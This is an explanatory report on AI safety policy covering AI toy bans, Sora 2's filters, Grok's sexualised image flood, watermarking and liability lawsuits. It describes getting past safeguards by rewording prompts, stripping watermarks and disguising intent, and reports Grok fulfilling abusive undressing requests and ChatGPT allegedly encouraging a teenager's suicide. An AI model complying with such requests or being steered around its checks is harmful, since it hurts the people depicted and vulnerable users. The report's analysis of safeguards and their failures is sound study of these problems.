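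Senators have proposed federal chatbot laws that could also apply to toys. The GUARD Act would ban AI companies from providing AI companions to minors, according to Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back*. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes the SAFE KIDS Act, unveiled in June 2026, which would set national requirements for chatbot providers on child safety, privacy and parental control. Neither proposal is specifically a toy safety law.

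The European Union's AI Act prohibits systems that exploit age-related vulnerabilities to distort a person's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. Brookings describes this as a ban on voice-activated toys that encourage dangerous behaviour. The ban might well cover a toy that urged a child to play with matches, but it might not cover one that only answered a question about where matches are kept. The EU's new toy safety regulation goes further by making manufacturers consider the risks that digital toys pose to children's mental health. It entered into force in January 2026, but most of its requirements apply only from August 2030.

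California's SB 867 bans anyone from making or selling a toy that includes a companion chatbot from 1 January 2027 until 2031, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026). The governor approved the moratorium on 10 September 2026. The law counts a physical product as a toy if it is made or "marketed" for under-16s to play with. Families may keep any such toy they already own.

A coalition of more than 155 groups and experts found Amazon listings that promoted AI toys for children as young as three while giving an age range of 16 to 18. The word "marketed" in the California law should prevent such a label from exempting a toy. The law's definition of a companion chatbot may be easier to get around. It refers to a system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over multiple interactions, so a manufacturer could argue that it excludes a toy with no lasting memory.

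The sponsor, Senator Steve Padilla, argues that these toys reached the market without proper safeguards (Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*). Hinduja objects that the law treats a toy with parental controls and automatic deletion of recordings the same as one with neither, which removes a reason to invest in safety. He also thinks that researchers can't learn how a year of ordinary use affects children if the toys aren't in homes. Long-term studies remain possible in other states, which still allow sales, though his objection would be serious against a worldwide ban. He favours enforceable safety standards instead of a ban, and he takes Kumma's quick repair as a sign that its maker would comply. Alilo's second failure suggests that other companies might need closer supervision.

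A ban also depends on enforcement. FoloToy ships Kumma from China, and PIRG bought recalled toys in 2025 even though selling them is illegal. Online marketplaces can stop many more sales than an inspector. On 23 November 2026 the coalition asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of AI toys for under-16s until independent tests show that they are safe. Both companies replied that they follow applicable laws, but did not promise a suspension. *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards* (2026), a trade blog post on toynews-online.biz, reports that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's moved to withdraw two tested toys. By 3 December, consumer advocates were urging states to ban AI toys for children, according to Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026).

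## What stops forbidden videos from being made and passed off as real?

A fake video can reach millions of people who have never used the service that made it. A company that offers AI video therefore has to stop users from making forbidden clips and keep permitted ones recognisable as AI-made after they leave the service. Permitted clips need to stay recognisable because a harmless clip can become harmful when someone else posts it. For example, a mock news bulletin from a comedy sketch becomes disinformation if a stranger passes it off as real.

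OpenAI tried to stop users of Sora 2 from making forbidden videos and from passing generated videos off as real. Sora 2 is a model that turns a written description into a short video with sound. OpenAI released it on 30 September 2025, with an app in which people shared their clips in a feed.

OpenAI has since closed Sora, but did not give misuse as the reason. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, but downloads had fallen 45 per cent by January. OpenAI was short of computing power and wanted to concentrate on fewer products. Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that making the videos cost 15 million dollars a day. The closure ended a deal for Disney to license more than 200 characters and invest 1 billion dollars. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora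 discontinuation*, the app and website closed on 26 April 2026, with developers' access to end on 24 September.

Sora may return under another company. In October, 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026) described OpenAI's talks with a start-up that makes AI video for film-makers. Its founders include the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg and Bill Peebles, Sora's former research lead. They had not settled whether the start-up would receive the model's weights. If it did, it would have to supply many of the safeguards itself, because OpenAI ran them outside the model. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* notes that xAI and Google continued working on video after OpenAI stopped.

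### How OpenAI checked a clip

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes checks at two points. Before generation, classifiers examined the user's text and any uploaded image, and a flagged request produced no video. After generation, the system examined frames from the finished clip, a transcript of its audio and a written description of the scene. This stage included a reasoning model that OpenAI had trained to apply its content policies to images as well as text.

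Checking the output catches some requests that got past the first filter, and also innocent requests that produced an unsafe clip. The transcript matters because a video of a man at a desk may be harmful only because of what he says. But a transcript preserves only the words, so it can't show that the voice sounds like a real person's. OpenAI later conceded in *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) that "perfect protections are difficult" for audio.

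OpenAI applied stricter limits to users who might be under 18 and to anything in the public feed. A clip could therefore be acceptable as a private draft but not in the feed. Software scanned the feed, users could report what they saw, and human reviewers concentrated on the most harmful cases.

To measure the second set of checks, OpenAI collected thousands of prompts from testers trying to get forbidden material. It ran them through a version of the model that refuses nothing and recorded what the filters did with the results.

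| Category | Unsafe clips blocked | Harmless clips wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content or nudity, no real person shown | 96.04% | 3.80% |
| Sexual content or nudity, real person shown | 98.40% | 2.40% |
| Forbidden political persuasion | 95.52% | 1.33% |
| Hate and extremism | 96.82% | 0.89% |
| Graphic violence | 95.10% | 3.00% |
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 5.40% |

Suppose users request a million clips in a day and 1 per cent of the requests are for sexual clips. At the rates in the first row, the filters would block 9,604 of the 10,000 sexual clips and let 396 through. They would also wrongly block 37,620 of the 990,000 harmless ones. Both kinds of error would probably be less common in practice, because the prompt filter would already have stopped some forbidden requests, and everyday harmless requests are likely to be easier to judge than those in a test set built from attacks.

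The table has no row for fraud, impersonation or false news. OpenAI acknowledged in the same document that some deceptive content is "highly contextual and not easily detectable by classifiers".

### Twenty false claims

NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, tested this weakness two weeks after the launch. In *OpenAI’s Sora*, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) took 20 false claims that had recently spread online and asked Sora for a video of each. They left out claims about named public officials, because OpenAI had said it would block those. If Sora rejected a request, they reworded it up to twice.

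Sora produced videos for 16 of the 20 claims, 11 of them at the first attempt. It initially blocked the other nine requests but accepted five of them once they were reworded. Most of the clips looked like news broadcasts with an invented presenter. Others showed the supposed event itself, such as a Moldovan election official destroying ballots or American immigration officers detaining a toddler. Sora made videos of all five claims that came from Russian influence operations.

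Twenty claims is a small sample, so if they were typical of false news in general, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 92 per cent. The result doesn't contradict the 95.52 per cent in OpenAI's table, because a fictional newsreader announcing a false story may not count as political persuasion. The four requests that Sora blocked were about a painkiller and autism, vaccines and cancer, the National Guard pepper-spraying protesters, and an attack on a British synagogue. Rubinson and Chomnalez could not tell why Sora blocked these and not the others.

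The ban on public figures worked better. The testers once obtained videos of a man resembling President Zelensky of Ukraine, but the same request failed on several accounts a few days later. Similar attempts with Donald Trump and Elon Musk also failed. OpenAI's spokesman said the company takes action when it detects misuse, and cited its rule against misleading people through impersonation, scams or fraud.

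### Consent from the living and the dead

For private individuals, OpenAI relied on consent rather than on recognizing them. Users who wanted to appear in videos recorded their face and voice in the app to create what OpenAI first called a "cameo" and later a "character". They decided who could use it and could withdraw permission at any time. They could also see and delete any video that included them, even other people's unpublished drafts. At launch, OpenAI blocked videos of all other living people, at least in principle.

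This is a strong design because the person in the video gives the permission. By March 2026, OpenAI had weakened it by letting users turn uploaded photographs of family and friends into videos after declaring that everyone pictured had agreed. Someone planning to humiliate a former partner could lie in that declaration, so the safeguard again depends on users following a written rule. OpenAI tried to compensate by filtering these videos more strictly than those made with characters, and more strictly still if the photograph showed a child.

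The original system had already failed for some well-known people. During the invitation-only launch, users made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his permission, and he took the matter to the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. According to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*, the union said that OpenAI apologised and promised to strengthen its safeguards together with the union and the main talent agencies. The policy had required performers to opt in from the start, so it did not change. Unlike Cranston, most people who find themselves in a fake video have no union or agent to call on. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's national executive director, told NPR (2025) that even rights holders could not feasibly find every use of their material.

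OpenAI's Sora allowed videos of dead public figures by default. Within three weeks, users had made clips of Martin Luther King Jr. shoplifting and saying racist things, as well as videos of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy and Kurt Cobain, according to NPR's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after ‘disrespectful depictions’*. Zelda Williams, daughter of the actor Robin Williams, publicly asked people to stop sending her videos of her father. In October 2025, OpenAI blocked depictions of King at his estate's request. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* (2025) reports that other estates could ask for the same.

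OpenAI defended the default by citing "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures. This argument has some merit, since a history teacher should not need a family's permission to show a president giving a speech. But an opt-out requires the family to find the videos and complain, and *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article on the University of Miami's law review site, objects that OpenAI acted only after the King videos had spread. The law gave OpenAI little reason to act sooner. In California, heirs control a celebrity's likeness for 70 years after death, but other states' rules differ and may not cover such videos. A provider could require heirs' consent for videos of the recently dead and allow videos of people who died long ago. Heirs of the recently dead would then no longer have to search for abuses, but they could block some satire and documentaries.

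### Grok and the undressed photographs

In January 2026 the same problem appeared on a much larger scale, mostly with still images. Anyone on the social network X could ask Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter a photograph that someone else had posted. Grok then posted the result as a public reply, so making the image also distributed it.

On 31 December 2025 Elon Musk, who controls xAI and X, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Users then flooded Grok's account with requests to undress women and sometimes children. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

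Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. The *New York Times* team used two AI models to sort 525,000 images and checked a selection by hand. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined over 20,000 images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate drew a random sample of 20,000, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports its results.

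| Count | Period | Share of images | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal attire | none given |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | at least 41% were sexualised images of women | 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 65% were sexualised | 3 million |

The results differ partly because the definitions differ. The Center included men and children and counted a person in swimwear as sexualised. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a separate count by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour over one day. This is roughly 160,000 a day, which supports the order of magnitude of the newspaper's estimate of 200,000 a day.

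The figure for children is less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised images of apparent children in its sample and estimated a total of about 23,000. Sampling error gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age could widen it. None of the counts could show who had consented, and some users will have altered photographs of themselves.

### Did the restrictions hold?

On 8 January X limited Grok's image-making to paying users. This reduced the number of images considerably, but paying users could still make the same kinds of images as before. Around 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing.

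On X itself, the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10 per cent by 13 and 14 January, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). Much of the drop therefore seems to have come before the second announcement. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account now largely ignored requests for bikinis, though it still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

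Grok's own app and website remained much more permissive. AI Forensics found images there showing full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January it was still finding some that showed people who appeared to be minors, which it reported to the French authorities. A think tank found nudity or sexual activity in an overwhelming majority of the Grok users' content it analysed in mid-January (Desmarais, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*). Some of this was by design, since xAI had introduced a "spicy mode" for adult content the previous summer.

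Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes a test in which nine Reuters reporters gave the chatbot clothed photographs of themselves and each other. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok fulfilled 45 of 55 requests for sexualised or humiliating pictures. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had told it that the person pictured was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 that they would use the picture to degrade the person. In a second round at the end of January, Grok fulfilled 29 of 43 requests. With so few attempts, the fall from 82 to 67 per cent could be due to chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused every identical or nearly identical request.

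The problem persisted for months. In April, after a report by NBC, X said it prohibited users from undressing real people with its tools. International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that WIRED later found such material on Grok's website, including images of a member of the US Congress. The material disappeared shortly after the magazine asked about it.

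Governments reacted quickly, but their investigations have been slow. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. When X announced its new measures, Ofcom (2026) called them "a welcome development" but kept the case open. The European Commission announced an investigation on 26 January. By 14 October, Ofcom had narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content and had not yet reached a provisional finding (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Ofcom can fine a company up to 18 million pounds or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

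In February, Ofcom (2026) also pointed out the limits of the Online Safety Act for AI chatbots. Many of the Act's duties concern content that users encounter from other users of the same service. A picture that Grok posts on X fits this description better than one a user makes privately in Grok's app, where the tests found the worst material.

### What the frames don't show

A filter that examines only the finished picture can't detect whether the person in it agreed. A photograph of a woman in a bikini looks the same whether she asked for it herself or a colleague made it to humiliate her. But this limitation doesn't excuse Grok's output, because the Reuters reporters had included that context in the request. A rapid analysis in CIR's *Grok'd* found that 72 per cent of 1,625 abusive requests concerned images of women, and that 98 per cent of these were sexualised. A provider could have recognised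 the pattern from the users' words. Where the words don't indicate abuse, it can require permission from the person depicted, as Sora did with its characters.

Satire is harder to restrict because the same clip can amuse people who know its creator and deceive people who receive it from a friend without explanation. In 2024 a YouTube creator used AI to imitate Kamala Harris's voice in a parody campaign advertisement. California then passed a law against deceptive election material, the creator sued, and a federal judge blocked most of the law on free speech grounds that October.

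A video may become deceptive only when someone posts it as real, after the provider's last chance to intervene. Suppose 19 of 20 mock news bulletins are for lessons, sketches or films, and someone will post the other one as real. If nothing in the requests or the clips sets that one apart, a filter must either block all 20 or allow all 20. A filter can still stop bulletins that repeat a known false claim, and a provider that kept a current list of such claims might have stopped many of NewsGuard's videos. However, such a list always lags behind new lies, and someone has to decide what belongs on it.

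### Marks that travel with the file

If a provider can't tell which clips will deceive people, it can mark all of them. OpenAI put a visible, moving watermark on videos that users downloaded from Sora. It also attached provenance data, a signed record of where the file came from, in a format maintained by an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA).

A C2PA record works much like a wax seal. The software that makes the video computes a hash, a short code that changes if the content changes. It writes a record that includes this code and the name of the tool, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone with the right software can recompute the code and check the signature against the company's public certificate. There are three possible results:

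- The record is present and matches. The file came from the named tool and nobody has altered it since.
- The record is present but doesn't match, so someone has changed either the file or the record.
- There is no record. The clip may be a genuine recording, the work of a tool that adds no records, or an AI video that has lost its record.

The third result is by far the most common, and viewers can conclude almost nothing from it. A record can also disappear without bad intent, for example when a social network compresses an uploaded video. C2PA is therefore better at proving that a file is authentic than at exposing a fake. A news agency can sign its footage and later show that nobody has altered it.

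Viewers can see a visible watermark without special software, but it is easy to remove. Rubinson and Chomnalez removed Sora's in about four minutes with free software, leaving only a slight blur. OpenAI did not answer their question about this. By March 2026, the company was saying that "many outputs" carried the moving watermark, though it promised one on every shared video made from a photograph of a person.

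Even an intact watermark doesn't help viewers who overlook it or don't know what it means. NewsGuard identified three Sora videos that supposedly showed police pepper-spraying left-wing protesters in October 2025. All three still had the watermark, yet they drew millions of views on X, Instagram and TikTok, and many users seemed to believe them.

An invisible watermark avoids some of these weaknesses. The provider makes faint changes across many pixels and frames, following a secret pattern, and a detector given the pattern can check for it. Because the pattern repeats throughout the video, it can survive compression or cropping that would destroy a C2PA record. Google adds such a watermark, SynthID, to its own models' images and videos.

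In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Hanlin Zhang, Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that, under assumptions they consider realistic, no watermark can withstand an attacker who can keep altering a file without lowering its quality. An invisible mark may still help identify videos from the many people who never try to remove it. In practice, though, each company's detector usually recognises only that company's mark, and people who run a downloaded model can leave the mark out.

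OpenAI also kept internal search tools that could match a suspicious clip to a video made with Sora, even if someone had removed every mark from it. Only OpenAI could use these tools. The company says it will permanently delete Sora users' data after a final export period. If the search tools depend on stored copies of the videos, that deletion will make old clips harder to trace after the service has ended.

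### Detection tools and platform labels

Detection software looks for traces of generation, such as unnatural motion or lighting, and needs no cooperation from the provider. However, it learns from past fakes and can miss newer ones. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Nuria Chandra and colleagues tested detectors on deepfakes that had circulated on social media in 2024. Open-source detectors that had done well on older academic collections did far worse on these. Commercial detectors did better but still fell short of human forensic experts.

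A detector is most useful to a journalist or investigator, who can combine its result with other evidence. Using one to label every video on a social network automatically would have the same problem as monitoring accounts for violence, because even a small error rate would mean falsely labeling a great many genuine videos. A false label can do serious damage if it discredits footage of a crime. A critic quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* blames Sora for making people unsure of what they see, whether it is comedy or "conflict footage from Iran". People caught on camera can exploit this doubt by calling a real recording fake.

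Most viewers depend on the platform to read a mark and show them a label. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded a Sora video with its C2PA record to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people look. The platforms could have read the mark, so the problem was more a lack of cooperation than of technology.

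The share of AI videos that viewers recognise because of a label is

share marked × share whose mark survives × share the platform labels × share of labels that viewers notice

In an invented example, 90 per cent of videos are marked, 50 per cent of the marks survive, the platform labels 50 per cent of the videos with surviving marks, and viewers recognise 60 per cent of the labelled videos. Viewers would then recognise 13.5 per cent of all the videos. Marking every video would raise this only to 15 per cent, whereas labelling every video with a surviving mark would raise it to 27 per cent. A partial system can also mislead viewers. In a 2020 study of headlines, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false stories made people more inclined to believe the false stories without warnings.

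### Undisclosed AI in political advertisements

Voters often depend on political campaigns to disclose their use of AI in advertisements. In April 2023, the Republican National Committee responded to Joe Biden's announcement that he would run again by releasing an advertisement that imagined his second term, including a Chinese attack on Taiwan. A small notice on the screen stated that AI had generated all the pictures.

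Less than two months later, Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign posted a video attacking Donald Trump that carried no such notice. It mixed real photographs with three apparently AI-generated ones of Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, the government scientist many Republicans blamed for pandemic restrictions, and viewers had no easy way to tell which pictures were real.

An advertisement that doesn't disclose its use of AI isn't necessarily deceptive or illegal. Voters lose very little if a campaign doesn't disclose that it generated a picture of a wheat field because that was cheaper than hiring a photographer. Many state laws require disclosure only when an advertisement misrepresents a candidate. But the DeSantis video shows that voluntary disclosure can fail even when the advertiser is easy to identify and has lawyers. Platforms that sell political advertising are well placed to improve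 disclosure because they can ask about AI before they accept payment and refuse the advertiser's next campaign if the answer was false.

### Removal and labelling laws

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images, including realistic AI fakes, of identifiable people without their consent. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal requirement.

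This helps people who could previously only plead with a website, but the Act covers only nudity and sexual acts. The Reuters reporters asked Grok for neither, and a woman whom Grok has put in a bikini may have no right to have the picture removed, however humiliating it is. Lawmakers could widen the definition, but they would then have to distinguish an abusive bikini picture from an ordinary one, which again depends on consent. Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation already object that the short deadline encourages platforms to delete lawful material without checking the complaint.

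Removal also begins only after publication, and it does little good unless it is complete. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Even after X removed a post, the image remained available at its direct address. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies in Britain that they had only weeks left to introduce measures that stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading. Such measures spare victims from having to report each copy.

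Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated video, images and sound in a form that software can detect, as far as technically feasible. People and organisations that use AI professionally must also disclose deepfakes, though a discreet notice is enough for evident satire or fiction. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these rules, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time to add the marks.

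The disclosure duty doesn't extend to private individuals acting for personal reasons, who made many of the Grok images. It covers professional propagandists, but they don't intend to comply. The duty on providers is more promising because it takes effect before anyone decides to deceive, and regulators can test whether a company's videos carry a working mark. However, the Act doesn't impose a general duty on social networks to show that mark to viewers, and seven of the eight platforms in *The Washington Post*'s test failed to do so.

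## Who is answerable when a user breaks the rules?

When someone uses a chatbot to cause harm, the victims often sue the company that made it, because the user may be dead, in prison or unknown, and rarely has enough money to compensate them. A court has to decide how much the usage policy matters. One view is that a user who accepted the rules and broke them bears the blame. The other is that a company must design its product to guard against misuse it can foresee, even if users agreed to the rules.

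### The arguments on each side

The case for blaming the user is strongest when an adult deliberately deceives the system. A fraudster who disguises a request has chosen to harm someone and has hidden that purpose from a company that might have refused. People don't usually sue a telephone company over a caller's lies. A provider liable for everything its users did would also protect itself by restricting all of them, so novelists and security engineers would lose useful answers because of other people's misuse.

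The first argument for blaming the company is that it can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing losses on this "cheapest cost avoider", which gives that party a reason to act. A provider can see patterns across millions of conversations and correct a fault for every user at once, while the victim of a fraudulent letter can do neither. The usage policy is a second argument for blaming the company, because a company that has forbidden a use in writing can hardly argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

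Usage policies can also give responsibility to people who are poorly equipped for it. Klyman points out that developers alone decide what counts as acceptable use. Users probably haven't read the rules and don't know when a safeguard is likely to fail. A bank can hire people to manage these risks, but a teenager in despair can't be expected to keep their own requests within the rules.

In California, where many of the current lawsuits are, a jury can divide the fault between the company and the user. If the damages were 10 million dollars and the jury put 30 per cent of the fault on the user, the company would pay 7 million.

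### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. They allege that the chatbot encouraged him and offered to help him write a suicide note. They also allege that OpenAI had technology to cut off forbidden conversations and used it for requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

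In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing the death. As quoted by Futurism, it attributed the harm at least partly to Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI accused him of breaking three rules by using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, using it for self-harm, and bypassing its safety measures. TechSpot reported that OpenAI also cited a clause that limits its liability and tells users not to rely on the chatbot's output.

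OpenAI's lawyers said in a court filing that ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine to sources of help more than 100 times and that he had repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". He told Carrier Management (2025) that OpenAI was blaming Raine for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

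The defence looks weak under contract law. California lets minors cancel most of their contracts, and lets their heirs do so if the minor has died. But OpenAI doesn't need a valid contract to argue that Raine misused its product. In a California product liability case, misuse excuses the manufacturer completely only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. Otherwise it may only reduce the damages.

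Of the three alleged breaches, the missing permission helps OpenAI little if the company let teenagers sign up without checking for it. The rule against self-harm suggests that the company expected some users to raise the subject. The alleged circumvention is OpenAI's best point, because it implies that the safeguards worked until Raine defeated them. The family could reply that the safeguards were badly designed if a distressed 16-year-old could defeat them with a simple false explanation. The outcome may depend on how much effort he needed, which the full conversations should show.

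No court appears to have ruled on this defence. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge combined the Raine case with 11 other lawsuits about ChatGPT, a move OpenAI supported and the Raine family opposed, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). The judge also paused the cases until a trial judge took over, and neither side could argue during the pause about whether the claims were legally sufficient. On 14 October the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits that they expect to join the combined cases, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

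### Carelessness and defective design

To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff must prove that the company owed a duty of care, fell short of it, and thereby caused the harm. American courts sometimes explain "falling short" with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A party is careless if it omits a precaution when

burden of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose a chatbot's users would cause $500 million in harm a year, and a written ban prevents a tenth of it, leaving $450 million. A filter that prevented a fifth of the remaining harm would save $90 million. If the filter cost $20 million, leaving it out would be careless under this test, even though all those users had broken the rules. The burden must also include the inconvenience to honest users whose requests the filter wrongly blocks, which a court may find hard to value in money.

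Under product liability law, a company can be liable for a defective design even if it was careful. The plaintiff often tries to show that a safer design was feasible. For example, speeding is illegal, but carmakers know that some drivers will speed, so they have to build cars that protect people reasonably well in a crash. The Raine family's point about copyright blocks is an argument that a safer design was feasible, since it suggests that OpenAI already had one and used it elsewhere.

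Product liability rules traditionally apply to products, not services. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a court treated the Character.AI chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific design features. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that OpenAI has described ChatGPT in the California cases as a "software based service". The distinction could decide the product liability claims in those cases. The article adds that engineers often can't trace a particular answer to a particular design choice. Plaintiffs can partly avoid this difficulty by criticising features around the model, such as a missing cut-off or a memory that encourages dependence.

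### Does American law protect a chatbot's own words?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This is why a person defamed in a Facebook post can usually sue the author but not Facebook.

This protection is a poor fit for a chatbot's replies, because the provider's own model writes them. The provider could argue that the user requested the reply and that the model learned from other people's texts, but a company loses the protection for content it helped to create, even in part. According to an article in the National Law Review, the defence is highly unlikely to succeed. The protection is a better fit for the user's own messages and for other people's posts that a chatbot merely displays.

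Courts have also become less willing to apply Section 230 to the design of social networks. In November 2025, a California judge rejected it as a defence and sent three cases about young users' mental health to trial (Atkins, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*, 2025). A second California judge reached a similar conclusion about TikTok's addictive features in a tentative ruling (Bloomberg Law, *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge*, 2026). If the way a site arranges other people's videos can fall outside Section 230's protection, text written by a company's own model should be even harder to protect.

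Companies can also invoke the First Amendment. In *Garcia*, the court let Character.AI assert its users' right to receive speech but wasn't prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech. OpenAI has raised free speech in a Florida suit by the widow of a victim of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the attacker plan the shooting, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she replied that the First Amendment doesn't cover such conduct.

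### What does a provider owe to strangers?

The victims of the Tumbler Ridge attack never accepted OpenAI's terms, so nobody can say they broke them. Their lawsuits raise the harder question of what a company must do for outsiders once it finds a dangerous violation.

Victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting and their families filed the first seven suits against OpenAI in April 2026. Thirty more plaintiffs followed at the start of September, bringing the total to 37 claims (Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, accusing it of walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)). Later that month, the province sued the company for failing to notify the authorities (Moon's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over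 Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026)).

The September complaints allege that OpenAI's software flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", that an internal safety team recommended telling the police, and that the company's leaders overruled it to protect its reputation. They also allege that the decision lay with OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) quotes Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who called that "absolutely false" and rejected the suggestion that the people making these decisions don't prioritise safety.

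OpenAI's lawyers first argued that any legal action should take place in British Columbia, according to *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Proctor, 2026). American judges can dismiss a case if a foreign court is much more suitable. A dismissal on this ground would not decide who is to blame, but the families would have to start again under Canadian law, where damages for suffering are usually much lower.

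OpenAI's other main argument is that it had no duty to warn anyone. American law generally doesn't require people to protect strangers from someone else. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient told his therapist he intended to kill a young woman, and later did. California's highest court held that the therapist's special relationship with the patient created a duty to protect her. OpenAI denies having the same duty as a therapist whose patient seriously threatens a "readily identifiable person", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). It argues similarly in the Florida case, adding that it could not have known what the attacker planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

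The comparison with therapists favours OpenAI in some ways. A therapist has professional training and meets a few dozen patients in person, while OpenAI has more than a billion users and mostly sees text. Even a therapist might have had no duty under the California rule unless the attacker named a victim in the flagged messages. But the plaintiffs say that trained staff, not just software, reviewed the messages, recognised a danger and recommended a referral. If that is true, the size of the user base is a much weaker excuse.

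The plaintiffs may be unable to use OpenAI's looser new referral criteria to prove negligence, because the federal rules of evidence generally exclude evidence of later safety improvements for that purpose. This exclusion exists so that companies don't put off repairs for fear of appearing to admit fault.

The victims and families also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the attacker. This claim concerns what ChatGPT wrote, so it doesn't require a special duty to warn, but it is hard to prove. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that social networks had not aided a terrorist attack merely by knowing that the group behind it used their services and failing to remove the group. A chatbot that gives one person tailored help is much more directly involved than a social network, but the plaintiffs would probably still have to show that the company knowingly took part.

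In court papers that became public on 7 December, OpenAI accused the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. It said that ChatGPT had refused the attacker's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. After ChatGPT gave a series of cautious replies in autumn 2025, the attacker said they were switching to another AI model, and their use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90 per cent.

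These numbers support OpenAI's claim that its safeguards were active. They don't show what ChatGPT provided when it didn't refuse, and one detailed answer could outweigh many refusals. The numbers may also help the plaintiffs, because a user who is refused 1,800 times is unusual, and a provider could count refusals and send such an account to a reviewer. The fall in use is better evidence for OpenAI on causation, particularly if the attacker did most of the planning elsewhere.

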